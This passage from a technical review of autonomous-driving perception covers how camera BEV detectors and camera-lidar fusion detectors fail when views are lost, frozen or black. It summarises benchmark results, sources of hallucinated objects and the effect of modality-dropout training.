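- Frame Lost drops frames at random, with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6.

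Two scores summarise the results. The corruption error (CE) compares a detector's shortfall from a perfect NDS with that of DETR3D, which serves as the baseline:

$$\text{CE}_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}^{\text{DETR3D}}_{i,l})}$$

The resilience rate (RR) is the share of its own clean score that a detector keeps:

$$\text{RR}_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\,\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

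Here *i* is the kind of damage and *l* is its level. The headline scores, mCE and mRR, average over all eight kinds, so weather and lighting dominate them. The separate results for Camera Crash and Frame Lost are more useful for studying lost views.

| Detector | Predicts depth | Clean NDS | RR, Camera Crash | RR, Frame Lost | CE, Camera Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | No | 42.2 | 67.7% | 61.7% | 100.0% |
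| PETR (VoVNet) | No | 45.5 | 64.3% | 61.4% | 99.1% |
| BEVFormer (base) | No | 51.7 | 61.0% | 58.3% | 95.9% |
| Sparse4D | No | 54.4 | 52.8% | 48.0% | 99.8% |
| BEVDet (ResNet-50) | Yes | 37.7 | 65.9% | 51.0% | 105.2% |
| BEVDepth | Yes | 40.6 | 65.0% | 52.8% | 103.1% |
| BEVerse (tiny) | Yes | 46.7 | 68.2% | 65.1% | 95.5% |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | Yes | 53.8 | 70.7% | 64.4% | 86.7% |

Detectors that were more accurate on clean images did not always lose less accuracy when cameras failed. Sparse4D scored 12 NDS points higher than DETR3D on clean images, but both averaged slightly under 29 under Camera Crash.

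Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors without explicit depth prediction are more robust, but their results only partly support this for lost cameras. Among the 22 detector variants with separate results, those without depth prediction kept an average of 64.9% of their NDS under Camera Crash, while those with it kept 66.5%. Under Frame Lost, those without it kept 59.2% and those with it kept 54.9%. The advantage of detectors without depth prediction is clearest in snow and darkness, where damaged images lead to wrong depth estimates.

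SOLOFusion had the smallest loss under Camera Crash. It combines short and long histories of frames and kept 70.7% of its performance, while versions with only one of the two histories kept about 65%. Using earlier frames does not explain the result by itself, since BEVFormer and Sparse4D also use them and lost more than most detectors.

How well a model coped with lost cameras also depended on its training. When Xie and colleagues trained DETR3D on damaged images, its NDS rose from 19.1 to 38.3 in snow, but only from 28.6 to 29.6 under Camera Crash. Training with hidden views, as in M-BEV, helped more, raising a PETR model's score under Camera Crash from 23.5 to 27.6. General pretraining did not help with lost cameras: one version of BEVDet kept 67.6% of its score without pretraining and 64.6% with it.

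The benchmark may understate the loss for some detectors that use earlier frames. In a separate comparison by Xie and colleagues, PETRv2 kept 83% of its NDS under Camera Crash, which removes at least two cameras. In the M-BEV test, it kept only 75% after losing the rear camera alone. The benchmark's 866,736 images are exactly the product of 6,019 annotated moments, six cameras, eight kinds of damage and three levels, so there are no damaged copies of the frames recorded between those moments. A detector that uses those frames as its history could still receive clean images from a camera that has supposedly failed.

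### Losing all six views

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, DETR3D fell from 34.3 to 0.0 mAP and from 42.8 to 0.0 NDS when all six views were missing. This is expected, since the detector has no other source of information. As with the fusion detectors that lost their lidar, a score of zero could mean that the detector reported either no objects or false ones. DETR3D may have given every box a very low confidence, or it may have placed boxes at the same learned positions in every frame.

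Detection can collapse even when the images aren't completely black. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.0 mAP for the same detector at the darkest of five simulated night levels. It scored 0.0 in the two heaviest levels of snow.

### Partly covered cameras and the direction of projection

Dirt and water usually hide only part of a view. Kumar, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, blurred parts of the nuScenes images using the shapes of real dirt patterns. They measured how well Simple-BEV, a model that samples image features from points in 3D space, marked vehicles on the BEV grid. With cameras alone, its IoU fell from 47.4 to 34.3. When they covered only the areas where neighbouring views overlap, it fell only to 45.3. In their examples, vehicles under the covered areas disappeared from the output, which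 is the no-detections failure.

A later study from the University of Limerick, *Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception* (2025), compared forward and backward projection. Forward projection pushes image features out into the grid, as lift-splat does. Backward projection starts from a place in the grid and fetches features from the images, as BEVFormer does. The study found that backward projection "seems to offer greater resilience to occlusion".

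A plausible reason is that a smeared image can mislead the depth estimate in forward projection, which puts features in the wrong cells. Backward projection fetches features from pixel positions that depend on the calibration, which dirt does not change. When a view is missing, there are no useful features to misplace. This fits the RoboBEV results, in which detectors without depth prediction had no advantage under Camera Crash.

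However, the evidence for the Limerick finding is limited. Under camera occlusion, the study reports a vehicle IoU of 45.6% for BEVCar, 37.9% for MMTraP and 36.0% for CVT, but these models differ in more than projection, and BEVCar also uses radar.

### Occupancy models

Occupancy models divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and label each one as free or as a class such as car or road. They can represent obstacles of any shape, but a missing camera affects them too. Xie and colleagues found that under Camera Crash, SurroundOcc's IoU fell from 31.4 to 19.9, and TPVFormer's mean IoU over all classes fell from 52.1 to 27.4.

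*M²-Occ* (Lin, Peng et al., 2026) tested SurroundOcc with up to five of the six cameras missing, then added two modules. One reconstructs the missing features from the edges of the neighbouring views. The other stores typical features for each class, such as "car", and uses them to sharpen uncertain voxels. Together, the modules raised the IoU from 13.6 to 20.2 with five cameras missing, and by 4.4 points with only the rear camera missing.

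When only one camera works, three of the five missing views have no working neighbour, so much of the improvement must come from what the model has learned about typical streets. That knowledge can raise the average score, but the model still can't use it to tell whether a van is in the lane.

### An unobserved sector looks the same as an empty one

A detector outputs a list of boxes, which doesn't show which areas went unobserved. If the front camera is dead and the detector reports nothing ahead, the planner may receive the same list as on an empty street. The problem is more direct in an occupancy model, which may label a voxel in the lost sector "free" although no camera has observed it.

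The network's internal features may still distinguish visible empty road from an area that no working camera covers. In lift-splat, a grid cell of visible asphalt receives features from the pixels that show the road, while a cell outside every working view receives none. But the output layer for vehicles only estimates whether a vehicle is present, so it can predict "no vehicle" for both cells.

The safeguard is an explicit record of what the cameras have observed. The software can calculate it for each grid cell *p*:

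$$O(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{6} h_i\,v_i(p)$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) is 1 if the cell lies within the view of camera *i*, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that camera is delivering usable images. If *O*(*p*) is zero, the cell is unknown, even if the detector detects no object there. BEVFormer and DETR3D already calculate which cameras cover each point, and lift-splat and PETR have the calibration needed to do so. On the nuScenes cars, a dead front camera would make the central 40 degrees unknown.

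The record needs more than one value per camera, because dirt may block only part of an image and a parked lorry hides the space behind it even from a working camera. Reconstructed features should not count as observations, because the model has inferred them from other views and its training.

The planner must then assume that unknown space may contain an obstacle. Suppose the last good image showed a clear lane for 40 metres and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The planner can therefore wait about 1.4 seconds before it has to start braking to stop within the road it has observed. This assumes that nothing has moved into the lane since the last good image.

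Under this rule, the planner has to distinguish ordinary occlusion from the loss of a whole sector, because it could not pass a parked lorry if it treated every hidden cell as blocked. The rule also depends on a correct value of *h<sub>i</sub>*. If black frames keep arriving on time and the software accepts them as usable, the record will mark the van's position as observed and the planner will treat it as free.

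## Where hallucinated objects come from when a view is missing or frozen

A model that loses a view can also report objects that are not there. Without a useful current image, it can still draw on an old image, its memory of earlier frames, typical scenes from training, or what it learned about a familiar street. Each of these can produce a hallucinated object, and a safeguard against one may not work against another.

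### Frozen frames

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its front view freezes. The last image shows a car parked partly in the lane, 20 metres ahead, and every repeated frame shows it at the same distance. The wheel sensors still report the car's true speed. A tracker calculates an object's speed along the road by adding the change in distance to the car's own speed:

$$v_{\text{object}} = v_{\text{car}} + \frac{\Delta d}{\Delta t}$$

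With a working camera, the measured distance shrinks by 15 metres every second, so the tracker computes a speed of 15 − 15 = 0 m/s. When the view is frozen, the measured distance does not change, so the tracker computes 15 + 0 = 15 m/s and reports a car moving at the same speed as ours.

This error can disable emergency braking. The controller in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* brakes when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) falls below 1.2 seconds. With a working camera, that would happen after another 2 metres, but the frozen view gives a closing speed of zero, so the controller does not brake. If the view recovers after 0.3 seconds and the system needs another 0.3 seconds to react, stopping in time requires a deceleration of more than 10 m/s², which is beyond the physical limit.

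The reported box is also a hallucinated object, because it moves with our car. Suppose our car safely passes the parked car at the kerb. Two seconds after the freeze, our car has driven 30 metres and the box is still 20 metres ahead of it, which is 30 metres beyond the real parked car. If our car now turns at 20 degrees per second, the box swings sideways at about 7 m/s, and the planner may brake for what appears to be a vehicle crossing the road.

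A related problem affects detectors that compare frames inside the network. Many align earlier frames using the car's own motion, on the assumption that objects stood still. *DORT* (2023) showed that this assumption causes depth errors that grow with the object's speed and the time between frames. In a frozen view, everything appears to move at the car's speed, so the errors that normally affect only moving objects could affect the whole view.

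Even a slightly old image makes detection worse. *PETRv2* tested its detector with delayed camera frames. A delay of 0.083 seconds lowered mAP by 3.2 points and NDS by 8.4, and a delay of 0.25 seconds lowered mAP by 9.2 points. Since mAP makes up half of NDS, the lower mAP accounts for only 1.6 points of the 8.4-point NDS drop. The rest came from less accurate boxes, probably mostly from wrong speeds, since a short delay hardly changes an object's size or heading.

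In rare cases, the data from one kind of sensor can stay frozen for over a minute, according to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022). In the paper's simulations, accuracy fell in proportion to the share of frozen frames.

### Memory of earlier frames

Some detectors keep the BEV features of earlier frames and shift them to account for the car's own movement. This keeps parked cars in the right place on the grid, but not moving ones. *BEVFusion4D* (2023) notes that moving objects can leave a smear across the grid, which gets worse as the model keeps more frames.

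How long a trace survives depends on how the model mixes old and new features. In a simplified memory, each new value *h* is a weighted average of the old value and the current feature *f*:

$$h_t = \lambda\,h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,f_t$$

Suppose λ is 0.8, an object starts with a strength of 1, and the model reports it while the strength is above 0.3. If the view's features are zero from then on, the model keeps reporting the object for five frames, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is 0.26. That is about 0.4 seconds at 12 frames per second, but 2.5 seconds at two frames per second. Real networks learn how to mix the features, so they have no fixed rate of decay.

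Other detectors store objects instead of grid cells. The tracker in *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) copies each object's features unchanged into the next frame and moves its box according to the last estimated speed. Suppose the camera fails when a pedestrian is 1.5 metres from the lane and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. Even if the pedestrian then stops at the kerb, the tracker's box enters the lane after one second. *DenseBEV* (2025) carries forward both BEV features and past detections, and treats the old detections like new candidates when it suppresses duplicates.

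Memory can create false objects even when every camera works. *Cyclic Refiner* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared BEVFormer with and without its memory on nuScenes. Memory raised mAP from 32.0 to 37.0 and reduced missed objects, but it also produced more false positives. In one example, a patch of background produced no box in the first frame, but the version with memory reported an object there in the next.

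The gap in false positives between the two versions grew as Guo and colleagues raised the confidence threshold. A planner that ignores low-confidence boxes would therefore still receive many of the extra false objects. The team reduced the problem by using the model's own detections to filter background out of the features before storing them. The filter depends on correct detections, so it may not help if the detector has already reported a hallucinated object.

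### Learned priors

A detector with no memory can still fall back on what was common in its training data. The object queries in *PETRv2* come from learned anchor points in 3D space. According to *Temporal Enhanced Training of Multi-view 3D Object Detector via Historical Object Prediction* (2023), each object query in BEVFormer learns to specialise in certain areas of the grid. A query for the kerbside lane can therefore be biased towards parked cars before it receives any image features.

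A simplified classifier shows how this bias can become a box. It adds a prior *b* to the image evidence *e* and converts the sum into a confidence score:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+e)}}$$

An average nuScenes frame contains 27 vehicles and pedestrians. If a detector has 900 queries, about 3% of them match an object, which corresponds to a log-odds prior of −3.5. With no image evidence, a query gets a score of 0.03, and a planner that ignores boxes below 0.3 never reacts to it.

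Suppose one query covers a spot where training images showed a car 40% of the time. With no evidence, its score is 0.40. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector reports a car there in every frame, and at 0.5 it reports nothing. The missing view can cause either a hallucinated object or no detections, depending on the threshold, which is set outside the network. A black image also leaves residual features, which can raise or lower the score.

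Grid cells can have priors too, which may be why the lift-splat network extended the lane ahead when its front camera was missing.

An alternative to a fixed threshold is to give the planner the confidence scores. *Driving Through Ghosts* (2020) trained a planner this way and found that additional false positives had only a weak effect on its driving. This works as long as false objects tend to have lower scores than real ones, but a strong prior can give false objects scores as high as those of real ones.

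### Memorised places

Some models also learn the layout of particular streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives in Singapore, Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Assigning whole regions of each city to training, validation or testing reduced the overlap to 0.2%.

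The team trained four planners on the original split and again on the geographically separate one. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training, although the original version had often seen the same places on other drives. NAVSIM scores a planned path out of 100 for safety, staying on the road and progress. When trained on the separate split, DiffusionDrive scored 6.1 points lower, Latent TransFuser (LTF) 3.8 and DrivoR 3.4. A planner without cameras or lidar scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive's score dropped by 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere.

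The predicted maps give more direct evidence of memorisation. About 65% of the map area was outside every camera image or hidden behind something. The table gives the intersection over union (%) for visible and hidden parts of the map.

| Map element and model | Original split, visible | Original split, hidden | Separate split, visible | Separate split, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, DiffusionDrive | 65.9 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
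| Road, LTF | 63.4 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 39.6 |
| Lane centre lines, DiffusionDrive | 32.4 | 35.4 | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| Lane centre lines, LTF | 24.5 | 26.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 |

Both models, when trained on the original split, predicted hidden road almost as well as visible road, and hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones. Neither model uses earlier frames, so short-term memory cannot explain this. On nuScenes, the mapping accuracy of another planner, SparseDrive, fell from 55.1 to 22.3 when the training and test data came from separate locations.

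In contrast, an earlier study by Löwens, Funke and Condurache found that removing Pittsburgh from the training data did not lower DrivoR's score on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the test with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes, both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. It is still unclear whether memorised places also affect scores on re-rendered scenes.

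All cameras worked in these tests, and the maps showed roads and lanes rather than vehicles. The tests show that a model can fill in what it can't see, but they don't measure what happens when a camera fails. If the front view goes black, a model may still recognise the street from the remaining cameras and predict the road ahead from memory. That prediction is often correct, which makes the missing view harder to notice, but it becomes dangerous when roadworks have changed the street. Poh and colleagues suggest that models might also memorise static objects, in which case a barrier that stood there during training could reappear as a hallucinated object.

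### Few tests count hallucinated objects

Few published studies count false positives when views are missing or black. The missing-camera tests of PETRv2, M-BEV and RoboBEV report scores such as mAP and NDS instead. In one visual example from Chen and colleagues, PETRv2 detected nothing in the view of the missing rear camera, which suggests that a lost view leads to missed objects rather than hallucinated ones. However, the detector in that test had no old images of the area to use.

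Hallucinated objects are less well measured than missed ones, partly because they are harder to define. Every annotated object in the lost sector can serve as a test for missed objects, but the number of false objects depends on the confidence threshold, which many benchmarks do not fix. A useful test would use the planner's threshold and count false objects in the lost sector separately from those in the rest of the scene. It would also run frozen and black views as continuous sequences, because single frames cannot show how long a false object lasts.

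### How injected errors affect driving

Researchers can measure the consequences of these errors without knowing how often detectors make them. The framework by Nascimento and colleagues injects errors by changing the list of objects that a simulated car receives from its perception software. They compared 9,661 crossings with injected errors to 8,695 without. In the crossings without injected errors, about 1% ended in a collision, and the car passed the nearest vehicle at an average distance of 8.6 metres.

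| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection | Reduction in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times | 1.4 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 times | 1.9 m |
| Rotated positions | 2.5 times | 1.7 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times | 1.6 m |
| Delayed data | 1.8 times | 1.1 m |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 times (not significant) | 1.5 m |

The delay most resembles a frozen view, because the framework holds the object data still and then replays the missed data. A delay of 0.29 seconds did not significantly change the odds of a collision, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled them. Errors that could last for the whole run multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for intermittent errors.

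*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers* measured needless braking, which Nascimento and colleagues did not. In its highway simulations, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. Most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds just after the false braking, which increased the risk of a rear-end crash.

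### Limits on memory and confirmation before hard braking

The software must limit how long it keeps an object in memory without a new observation, and this limit varies between systems. The tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections. The driving system in *ADPerf* (2025) waits more than one second before dropping it.

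A very short limit on how long the tracker keeps undetected objects also causes problems. In *ADPerf*, dropped frames made the tracker delete real obstacles, which then returned as new objects with no history. The system predicted their paths badly and replanned so often that the car stopped moving.

The time limit for keeping an unseen object in memory should depend on how quickly the object could move away from its predicted position. If the software predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking at 1.5 m/s, but the pedestrian could stop at any moment, a planner that can tolerate an error of 1 metre can rely on the prediction for about 0.7 seconds. A parked car can stay in memory longer. When the limit expires, the software should mark the area as unknown, not free.

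The timer for expiring a remembered object must also start at the last real observation. When a view is blank, a remembered object can lead the detector to report the same object again. If that report resets the timer, the memory never expires. Repeated frozen frames would reset the timer in the same way.

Hard braking needs a further check. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers*, requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. That rule removes brief phantoms, but an object from a frozen frame or a strong prior can appear in every frame. Confirming the object with a second kind of sensor can catch these lasting errors. In the frozen-view example, a working radar would show the parked car approaching at 15 m/s, which contradicts the constant distance in the images. It would also detect nothing on the empty road where the camera's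 box appears later.

The second sensor can also be wrong: *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists lidar-to-lidar interference and radar reflections that create ghost targets. These errors have different causes from a frozen camera, so the two sensors are unlikely to report the same false object in the same place. Agreement between two cameras on the same failed computer is much weaker confirmation, because their errors share a cause.

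At 15 m/s, the car travels 4.5 metres during a 0.3-second wait for confirmation. The planner can start braking gently at once and brake hard when the second sensor also detects the possible pedestrian. If that sensor has failed or cannot see the area, the planner should not treat the lack of a detection as evidence that the road is clear.

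## Camera and lidar fusion: which sensor's loss disables the detector, and how training changes this

Confirming an object with a second sensor works best if each sensor produces its own list of objects. A fusion detector instead combines camera and lidar features inside one network before detecting objects, so a fault in one sensor can make the other's data less useful. With ordinary training, most fusion detectors still work without any cameras but detect almost nothing correctly without lidar, even when the camera images are good. Changing the training can prevent much of this failure, but even then a fusion detector without lidar usually performs no better than a camera-only detector.

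### BEVFusion stacks two feature maps

Two research groups have published detectors called BEVFusion, which later studies distinguish as BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-AD. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, describe how the MIT version works:

1. The camera branch uses lift-splat to turn the images into a BEV map.
2. The lidar branch divides the point cloud into small 3D cells, processes them with a convolutional network and adds up the features in each vertical column. This gives a second BEV map.
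3. The software concatenates the two maps, so each grid cell holds a list of camera values next to a list of lidar values.
4. A convolutional encoder mixes the two lists, and an output network predicts the boxes.

The last two steps centre on one operation:

$$F_{\text{fused}} = \mathcal{E}\bigl(F_{\text{cam}} \oplus F_{\text{lidar}}\bigr)$$

Here ⊕ joins the lists and 𝓔 is the encoder. The encoder has a fixed set of learned weights for each list, so it needs values in both. If a sensor is missing, the software has to fill that sensor's part of the joined list, usually with zeros.

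### TransFusion and CMT fuse through queries

*TransFusion* (2022) introduced a two-stage detector. It first creates queries where the lidar features respond most strongly, so the lidar determines which locations the detector examines. The queries then collect details from the lidar map and the images, using attention to select the relevant parts of the images, and the camera data refines the detections.

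*Cross Modal Transformer* (CMT; Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the sensors more equally. It extends PETR by adding lidar tokens to the image tokens. The image tokens keep their position codes from PETR, and each lidar token gets a code for its position on the BEV grid.

The queries start from 3D anchor points spread around the car. CMT projects each anchor into both coordinate systems and adds the two codes:

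$$\Gamma_q = \psi_{pc}(A_{pc}) + \psi_{im}(A_{im})$$

A<sub>pc</sub> and A<sub>im</sub> are the anchor's positions on the lidar grid and in the images, and the two ψ functions are small networks. Each query takes a weighted average over a single list of all the tokens. If the lidar fails, the list contains only image tokens, so CMT doesn't need to fill in zeros for the missing data.

### Losing the lidar does far more damage than losing the cameras

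Zhang and colleagues compared these detectors on nuScenes-R, a version of nuScenes with simulated sensor failures. The camera test replaces all six images with zeros, and the lidar test removes every point. The table gives mAP.

| Detector | Modality dropout in training | Both sensors | Cameras lost | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | No | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion-AD | No | 68.1 | 57.3 | 0.0 |
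| TransFusion | No | 66.8 | 61.1 | 0.1 |
| SparseFusion | No | 70.9 | 57.8 | 0.0 |
| CMT | Yes | 69.7 | 61.0 | 37.8 |

BEVFusion-MIT loses 16% of its score without cameras and all of it without lidar. TransFusion loses less without cameras, probably because the images only refine objects that the lidar has already located. CMT is the only detector in the table that still works without lidar, and the only one trained with missing sensors.

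Even when BEVFusion loses only its cameras, it does worse than a version trained on lidar alone. The lidar-only version scores 64.7, according to Kumar and colleagues. The fused BEVFusion-MIT scores 56.2 without its cameras, about 8 points lower. Other teams measured 58.8 and 61.8 for the fused detector without cameras, which are also below 64.7.

### Why the working cameras do not help

Lidar gives precise positions in every ordinary training example, so the network relies on lidar and faces little pressure to learn to locate objects from images alone. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues) measured this preference in a detector that learns how much weight to give each sensor in each of 256 feature channels. The weights added up to 149.9 for lidar and 106.1 for the cameras, even though a quarter of the training examples contained only camera data.

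The zeros that replace the lidar features then create a second problem in detectors that concatenate. Suppose one value in the encoder combines a lidar feature *ℓ* and a camera feature *c* as follows:

$$y=\max(0,\;0.9\,\ell+0.3\,c-0.6)$$

If both sensors see the delivery van, *ℓ* and *c* are 1 and *y* is 0.6. Without the camera, *y* falls to 0.3, which still signals an object. Without the lidar, the sum is −0.3 and *y* becomes 0. The camera feature is as strong as before, but the encoder has learned to give it only a small weight, so it never crosses the threshold on its own.

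The camera branch may also need lidar to work properly. In Zhang and colleagues' BEVFusion-based detector, one image path uses lidar geometry to place image features on the grid, while another estimates depth from the images. Without lidar, the finished detector scored 0.0 when restricted to the lidar-guided path and 31.6 when restricted to the depth-estimating path.

That test probably exaggerates the importance of the guidance. With four lidar beams still working, the model scored only 0.1 when forced to use the lidar-guided path, while the original BEVFusion-MIT scored 41.2 under the same conditions. Joint training evidently made the later layers depend on a mixture of the two paths.

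TransFusion depends on lidar more directly, because an empty point cloud produces no strong lidar responses and so leaves the queries without useful starting places. Yan and colleagues list no camera-only result for it.

### Training matters more than architecture, but both matter

Two teams each compared versions of one network trained with and without missing sensors, which separates the effect of training from that of architecture. Yan and colleagues used CMT, and Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaBEV*, used a BEV detector designed to accept either sensor or both.

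| Detector | Training | Both sensors | Cameras lost | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | Always both sensors | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| CMT | With missing sensors | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| MetaBEV | Always both sensors | 67.4 | 62.4 | 2.9 |
| MetaBEV | With missing sensors | 68.0 | 63.6 | 39.0 |

Both architectures can run without lidar, but after ordinary training their output without it was nearly worthless. Training with missing sensors raised the score without lidar by 36 to 38 points and slightly improved the score with both sensors.

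To compare architectures, Wang and colleagues retrained three detectors with the same data and the same rate of missing sensors. Without lidar, BEVFusion scored 22.6, their own version of MetaBEV 25.9 and UniBEV 35.0. Architecture therefore accounted for about 12 points in that comparison, roughly a third of the effect of training. The detectors' image networks also differed, but BEVFusion scored lowest despite having the most powerful one.

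### Modality dropout and its probabilities

These experiments use modality dropout, a training method that randomly removes one kind of sensor from some training examples. In the van example above, the network would have to give the camera feature a larger weight, because in some training examples only the camera would show the van.

CMT and UniBEV are trained with both sensors in half of the examples, only lidar in a quarter and only cameras in a quarter. For MetaBEV, each of these three cases makes up a third of the examples. Using Grace-BEV, their extension of BEVFusion, Zhang and colleagues showed that the proportions matter. They kept both sensors in half of the training examples and divided the other half in different ways.

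| Training examples without lidar | Training examples without cameras | mAP, both sensors | mAP, lidar lost | mAP, cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

A detector mainly tolerates the sensor losses it was trained on. When Grace-BEV was trained without examples of missing lidar, it scored 5.2 when the lidar failed. When it was trained without examples of missing cameras, it scored 34.8 when the cameras failed, well below the 56.2 of the original BEVFusion-MIT, which was trained without dropout. Training only for lidar failure had made the detector worse at handling camera failure. The score with both sensors working hardly changed across these training setups, so a test with working sensors would not have revealed the difference.

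In the same experiment with UniBEV, omitting single-sensor training reduced lidar-only scores less than camera-only scores. UniBEV scored 45.5 on lidar alone when its training never included lidar alone, compared with 58.2 under balanced training. Its score on cameras alone fell from 35.0 under balanced training to 3.0 when its training never included cameras alone.

Training with sensor dropout also helps with some partial failures. CMT's training simulated only the complete loss of a sensor, yet the model scored 41.7 in Zhang and colleagues' test when the lidar covered only 120 degrees, compared with 20.1 for TransFusion. But these training schemes represent a lost sensor with zeros, an empty point cloud or no input. This does not prepare the network for a frozen image or an old lidar sweep, both of which contain realistic features from the wrong moment.

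### The disputed cost of dropout

Training with dropout can also make a detector worse when both sensors work. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training BEVFusion-MIT this way lowered its score with both sensors from 66.9 to 56.1 and raised its score without lidar only to 12.1. Three teams have trained a BEVFusion detector with dropout, and their results differ widely.

| Team | Both sensors | Cameras lost | Lidar lost |
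|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 68 | 63 | 32 |
| Wang and colleagues | 58.7 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 |

Scores without lidar vary by 20 points, more than the difference between architectures in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Part of this variation comes from general training choices. Wang and colleagues left out data augmentation, the random flips and rotations that usually improve accuracy, and warn that this lowers all their scores.

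Whether the camera branch is trained first may explain more. Grace-BEV starts from a trained camera-only detector. When Zhang and colleagues skipped that stage, its score fell from 68.3 to 23.4 with both sensors and from 32.8 to 2.1 without lidar. If the camera branch is weak, the network can learn little from the examples without lidar, and those examples may then disturb what it has learned about lidar. CMT and MetaBEV improved slightly with both sensors, which shows that the large drop is avoidable.

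### Fusing only the sensors that work

Several designs avoid placeholder values by leaving a missing sensor out of the calculation. MetaBEV does this with attention. It starts with a grid of 180 by 180 learned queries, one for each place around the car, and each query samples features from the available BEV maps. For one attention head, the update is

$$\text{output}(p)=W\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{available}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}A^x_k\;W'\,x\bigl(p+\Delta p^x_k\bigr)$$

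Here *x* is the camera map or the lidar map, and *K* is the number of samples the query takes from each map. The offsets Δ*p* determine where the query samples near position *p*, and the weights *A* determine how much each sample counts. *W* and *W′* are learned matrices. Each sensor has its own small network for choosing offsets and weights, so the software can drop one sensor's terms without changing the other's calculation.

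UniBEV uses a weighted average instead. For each feature channel, training sets one camera weight and one lidar weight that add up to 1:

$$F_{\text{fused}} = \bar{A}_C\odot F_C+\bar{A}_L\odot F_L$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. If a channel has a lidar weight of 0.7 and a camera weight of 0.3, losing the lidar raises the camera weight to 1, which keeps the signal from shrinking to 30% of its size.

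Avoiding zeros made only a small difference. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary concatenation in UniBEV and trained it with the same dropout, the camera-only score fell from 35.0 to 34.4. Most of UniBEV's advantage over BEVFusion seems to come from how it builds its BEV maps. It uses the same attention method and starting queries for both sensors, so the camera map and the lidar map respond to an object in the same place. BEVFusion and MetaBEV build the camera map with lift-splat and the lidar map differently.

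Wang and colleagues also provide rare evidence on the kinds of errors that follow a lidar failure. In their example scenes with cameras alone, BEVFusion missed several objects, while MetaBEV tended to report objects that did not exist. The scenes are too few to show how often each error occurs, but they suggest that two fusion detectors with similar scores can fail in opposite ways and would need different safeguards.

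Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, tried the simplest version of the idea on BEVFusion. They gave the two maps the same number of channels and passed them to one shared encoder:

$$F_{\text{in}}=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,(F_{\text{lidar}}+F_{\text{cam}}) & \text{both available}\\ F_{\text{lidar}} & \text{only lidar available}\\ F_{\text{cam}} & \text{only cameras available}\end{cases}$$

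Each training example appeared in three forms: with both sensors, with lidar alone, and with cameras alone. With both sensors, the detector scored 67.4, compared with 66.9 for BEVFusion. With lidar alone, it scored 64.5 to BEVFusion's 56.4, almost matching a detector trained only on lidar. With cameras alone, it scored 20.0 to BEVFusion's 1.1, still far below UniBEV. The networks that extract the camera and lidar features were frozen, so training could not improve the camera features.

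As with masking a camera view, the software must detect that the sensor has failed. Otherwise black images still enter the average and weaken the lidar signal.

### Sending each query to a suitable decoder

Other designs let the network judge the sensors from their features. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, built a detector called MoME with three decoders, or "experts". One reads only lidar features, one reads only camera features and one reads both. A router examines the features near each query's position and calculates three probabilities:

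$$\mathbf{p}_i=[\,p_{i,\text{lidar}},\;p_{i,\text{camera}},\;p_{i,\text{both}}\,]$$

The router sends each query to the expert with the highest probability. Park and colleagues first trained the experts with both sensors working. They then froze the experts and trained the router with the lidar missing in a third of the examples and the cameras missing in another third. The label for each example was the expert for the sensors that were working.

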